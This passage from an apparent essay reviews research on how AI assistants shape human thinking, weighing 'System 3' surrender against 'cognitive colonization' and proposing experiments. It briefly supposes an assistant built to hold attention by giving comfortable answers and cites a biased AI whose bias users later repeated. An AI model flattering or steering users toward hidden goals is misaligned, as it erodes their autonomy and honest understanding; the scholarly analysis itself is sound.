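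They present it as an alternative to Shaw and Nave's account, in which AI is a "System 3" to which people may surrender their judgment. They first argue that this surrender is just deference, as when a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, and they expect people would follow a confident human adviser in much the same way. They also object that Shaw and Nave study people who decide whether to ask a chatbot, whereas AI increasingly acts before anyone asks. Finally, they find it contradictory to call AI a system of the mind and then say that people surrender to it, because people don't surrender to themselves.

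The comparison with doctors is reasonable, but Shaw and Nave's experiments had no human adviser, so they didn't test whether people would follow one as readily as the chatbot. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also cite work by Glickman and Sharot in which interacting with AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did. If that holds for reasoning puzzles too, a human adviser might have less influence than the chatbot.

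AI often acts before anyone asks, but the effect of an unrequested summary, like Ana's "1869", isn't an availability effect. Evidence about such summaries can't show how an assistant affects thinking when it displays nothing.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues are mainly concerned about what they call cognitive colonization. This happens when AI becomes so integrated into a person's thinking that she takes its judgments as her own, even though outsiders have set its goals. She can't see those goals and would reject their influence if she thought about it. For example, an assistant designed to hold her attention might keep giving her comfortable answers when she would rather learn something. They describe colonization as a theoretical construct that researchers have not yet cleanly isolated.

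This account has to explain how something can be part of a person and still threaten her from within. Its proponents reply that System 1 already does this when it produces biases she would reject. AI differs, in their view, because it is integrated but not "native", meaning realised in the biological brain, much as a naturalised citizen is fully a citizen but arrived by another route. Drawing the line at the brain is awkward for a theory based on Clark and Chalmers, who deny that the skull marks an important boundary. Advertising and propaganda can also leave other people's goals in someone's brain. It seems to matter more who shaped the influence and whether she can examine it than where it is located.

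As evidence, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people did a simulated medical task with a biased AI, then repeated its bias when they worked without it. This shows that the AI had a lasting influence, but so can ordinary learning. A student who learns a mistake from a textbook may repeat it later. To test better for colonization, researchers would give people the same biased advice from an AI, a person or a book, and compare how long the bias lasts, whether people think the judgments are their own, and how easily they correct them. They would also have to vary the AI's goals and find out whether people reject the influence once they know about it.

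### Whether the worry is overstated

*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* views reliance more favourably, arguing that a system someone repeatedly uses to develop ideas may be taking part in her thinking rather than replacing it. On that view, treating all heavy use as a loss of autonomy overstates the problem. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a similar but more guarded position in a 2025 paper by Andy Clark. Clark thinks AI can in principle extend the mind, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", practices that keep the thinking they delegate from weakening their own.

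Evidence for this more hopeful view would have to show that people who use an assistant can explain their conclusions, catch its mistakes and leave it alone when they have reason to. Showing that they produce better work wouldn't be enough, since they could do that by copying. Tanesini's definition of intellectual autonomy is a useful standard here: the ability to form, revise and sustain beliefs responsibly in the light of one's own reasons.

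Researchers could apply that standard to an unused assistant by asking people who have one available to defend their answers before consulting it, then comparing their reasons with those of people who have no assistant. If the reasons were equally good, remembering fewer details or spending less time on a question would not by itself show a loss of autonomy. Accuracy scores would not reveal a loss if people with the assistant gave the same answers but could no longer explain them.
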